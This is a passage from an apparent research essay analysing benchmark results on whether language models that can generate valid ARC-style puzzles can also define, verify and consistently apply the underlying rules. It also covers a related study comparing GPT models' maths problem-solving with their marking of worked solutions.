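The last two rows show how far the abilities go together. If they overlapped fully, the share of tasks with five passes would equal the lowest of the five scores. The actual shares range from a fifth (Claude) to half (Gemini) of the way from independence to full overlap, and some of the overlap comes from easy tasks.

Scores on the ordinary ARC test don't reflect these differences. Gemini and Claude score almost the same on it, but Gemini's rate of passing all five tests is 20.6 percentage points higher. Kimi has the lowest score on the ordinary test, yet it passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax.

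On the 50 new tasks the team wrote by hand, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. Part of the drop from the ordinary test comes from the scoring, since five tests give a model more chances to fail than one. Beger and colleagues didn't give the five tests to people, so it isn't known how often a person who solves an ARC task would pass all five.

#### What a valid new pair says about the definition

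The published counts can also be used to calculate how often a model that made a valid new pair had written a working program for the same task. A program counts as working here if it gives the correct outputs for the task's own examples and its original test. The table combines the counts for the five models.

| Result of the generation test | Share with a working program, public tasks | Share with a working program, new tasks |
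|---|---|---|
| Valid pair | 81% | 39% |
| Invalid pair | 49% | 17% |

Making a valid pair and defining the rule are clearly related. But when a model makes a valid pair, the odds that it also has a working program are only about 1.6 times as high on the public tasks and 1.8 times as high on the new ones. On the new tasks, most valid pairs came from models that couldn't write a program that fit even the examples they were given.

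One reason a model can make a valid pair but fail to write a correct program is that it chooses which pair to make, and the models often chose the simplest they could. In the ARC task with pink rectangles, the output adds green borders and turns the holes yellow. A pair whose rectangles have no holes would obey the rule even if the model had missed the part about holes, but a program has to handle rectangles with and without them. A model may also know the rule and fail to turn it into code, although this seems to be the smaller problem, since 84% of the failed programs on the public tasks ran and returned a wrong grid.

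The models were worst at recognising faults when the faults were most plausible. On the new tasks, they wrongly accepted at most 23% of the outputs from damaged verifiers, but 47% to 71% of people's mistakes. GPT-4 similarly had trouble with subtly wrong summaries in 2023. To test whether a puzzle generator can also recognise its rule, a tester should therefore use near misses, such as a row of (3, 4, 6) for "rises by one", rather than random panels.

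#### Contradicting a correct program

Beger and colleagues also checked whether a model's program agreed with its answers in the classification, generation and inversion tests. On the public tasks, working programs agreed with 99.1% of correct answers but only 21.1% of wrong ones. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly.

A working program will normally disagree with a wrong answer, so the 21.1% is not very striking. The overall error rates of models with a working program are more useful. By the published counts, these models failed to make a valid pair 16% of the time and misjudged 7% of the individual pairs in the classification test. The closest figure from the 2025 study is the 40% failure rate for generating after a correct definition. The concepts and models differ, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress, but the gap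 between defining and generating is much smaller in PotARCin.

### Solving a problem and marking an answer

Producing and recognising can also be compared in mathematics, because a model can both solve a problem and mark someone else's solution to it. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, had GPT-4 and GPT-5 do both. GPT-5 solved 97.4% of 400 school-level word problems, but was right only 49.3% of the time when it had to name the first wrong step in a worked solution or say that there was none.

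Even the 49.3% overstates how well GPT-5 finds mistakes. Judging from the study's figures, about 48% of the worked solutions had none, so a program that always answered "no error" would have scored almost as well. When a solution did contain an error, GPT-5 identified the right step 4.8% of the time.

That figure may reflect how GPT-4 numbers steps more than how well it does mathematics. The dataset numbers the steps from zero. In one solution, for the tangent of 315°, the mistake is in step 2. GPT-4 described the mistake correctly but placed it in step 3, which would be right if the numbering started from one. A model that always counted this way would be marked wrong on every faulty solution even if it found every mistake. Numbering doesn't explain all the errors, since in another case GPT-4 named step 5 when the mistake was in step 2.

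Both models were 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate at marking solutions to problems they had also solved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that being able to solve a problem supports being able to assess it. But easy problems probably have more worked solutions without errors, which the models were good at recognising, so the same difference could appear even if solving didn't help with marking. Comparing accuracy on only the faulty solutions would rule out this explanation.

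*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) used a different method to find a link between producing and judging. Its models chose between two revisions of an answer, one of which used feedback from a user and so should have been better. They chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where they could improve an answer by themselves, and 72.2% of the time where they could not. Models therefore tend to judge less well where they produce less well, so a model that checks its own puzzles will tend to be least reliable on the rules it has learned least well.

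### Slips, prompts and missing rules

A defender of the models could reply that these mismatches don't show that a model lacks the rule. Someone who knows how to add still makes mistakes in long sums, and someone who knows a rule may misread a question about it. Likewise, a model could have the rule but make mistakes applying it, or respond to a prompt in a way the tester didn't intend. This reply can be tested in several ways.

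#### Repeating the test

A model that hasn't learned a rule should fail in every run, while one that only slips should fail in some runs and pass in others. GPT-5.4 passed all five PotARCin tests on 185 public tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both. So about a fifth of its passes in each run didn't recur in the other.

On the 20 tasks they used for repeated testing, Beger and colleagues compared running each of the five tests once with running a single test five times. The first exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, and the second did so 20.2% of the time. Most of the failures that look like a gap between abilities could therefore have appeared on one test alone. Without the generation test, the figures are nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. But GPT-5.4 had already passed every test on these 20 tasks, so they were the least likely to reveal a missing rule.

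#### Looking at the pattern of mistakes

A model that has learned the wrong rule should make mistakes that fit that rule. Suppose a model is asked for rows that follow "rises by one" and occasionally produces one such as (3, 4, 6). If the mistakes occur in different places, they are probably slips. But if the model makes a mistake whenever a row contains circles, it has probably learned a different rule.

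PotARCin allows a version of this check, because a model's program shows which rule it had in some form. When a model had a working program but made an invalid pair, the pair still obeyed the program about 37% of the time. In those cases, the model seems to have consistently followed a rule other than the one in the verifier. Some of these rules may be reasonable readings of the examples. The other 63% of the invalid pairs broke the model's own rule, so they look more like slips.

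It also helps to ask the model whether its own example is correct. Mancoridis and colleagues describe GPT-4o explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, writing lines that didn't rhyme and then recognising that they didn't. They think this combination is incompatible with any human understanding of the concept. But GPT-4o could also have understood the scheme and failed to carry it out. A person who couldn't find a rhyme would normally notice before handing in the poem, whereas GPT-4o had no chance to revise.

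#### Giving the model time, or the rule

When Beger and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 without its usual step-by-step thinking, its score fell from 78.9% to 58.0% on generation and from 71.5% to 62.0% on classification. The network was the same in both cases, so many of the extra failures weren't caused by a lack of stored knowledge. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) similarly reports that models that had picked up a structure from their prompt often couldn't use it in a new task. Reasoning models did well but not perfectly.

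However, thinking may have helped Claude to find the rule in the examples or to apply it without slips. A tester can separate these effects by stating the rule, as O'Brien and colleagues did with altered arithmetic. This would be easy to do with the 50 new PotARCin tasks, which come with written statements of their rules.

#### Changing the prompt

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, show that asking a model to assess a text rather than write it changes the probabilities the model gives to the text's words. They had a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then measured the probability it gave to each word of the same poem after other prompts, some of which were reworded requests for a poem, while others presented the poem and asked for a rating or an opinion. On average, the probabilities moved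 about 1.8 times as far after the prompts asking for an assessment as after the reworded requests. Four other small models showed the same effect.

This means that a model's judgement of a puzzle isn't a direct measure of the knowledge it used to make the puzzle, though it doesn't show that the models were worse in either role. Marklová and colleagues cite Hu and Levy (2023), who found that models' stated judgements about language can differ from the probabilities they give to the words themselves.

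A tester with access to these probabilities can therefore check recognition without asking for a judgement. After "(1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4,", the model should give 5 a higher probability than 6. If it does but still says that a matrix ending in 6 is valid, the problem is probably in how it responds to the question. If it favours 6 or rates the two about equally, asking a different question is unlikely to help.

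The reply that a failure to recognise a rule may be only a slip also weakens generated puzzles as evidence, because a success in making a puzzle may likewise be only a lucky choice of an easy case. A tester should therefore decide before the test which failures will count as slips, for example those that disappear in at least four of five repeats, and apply a similar standard to successes.
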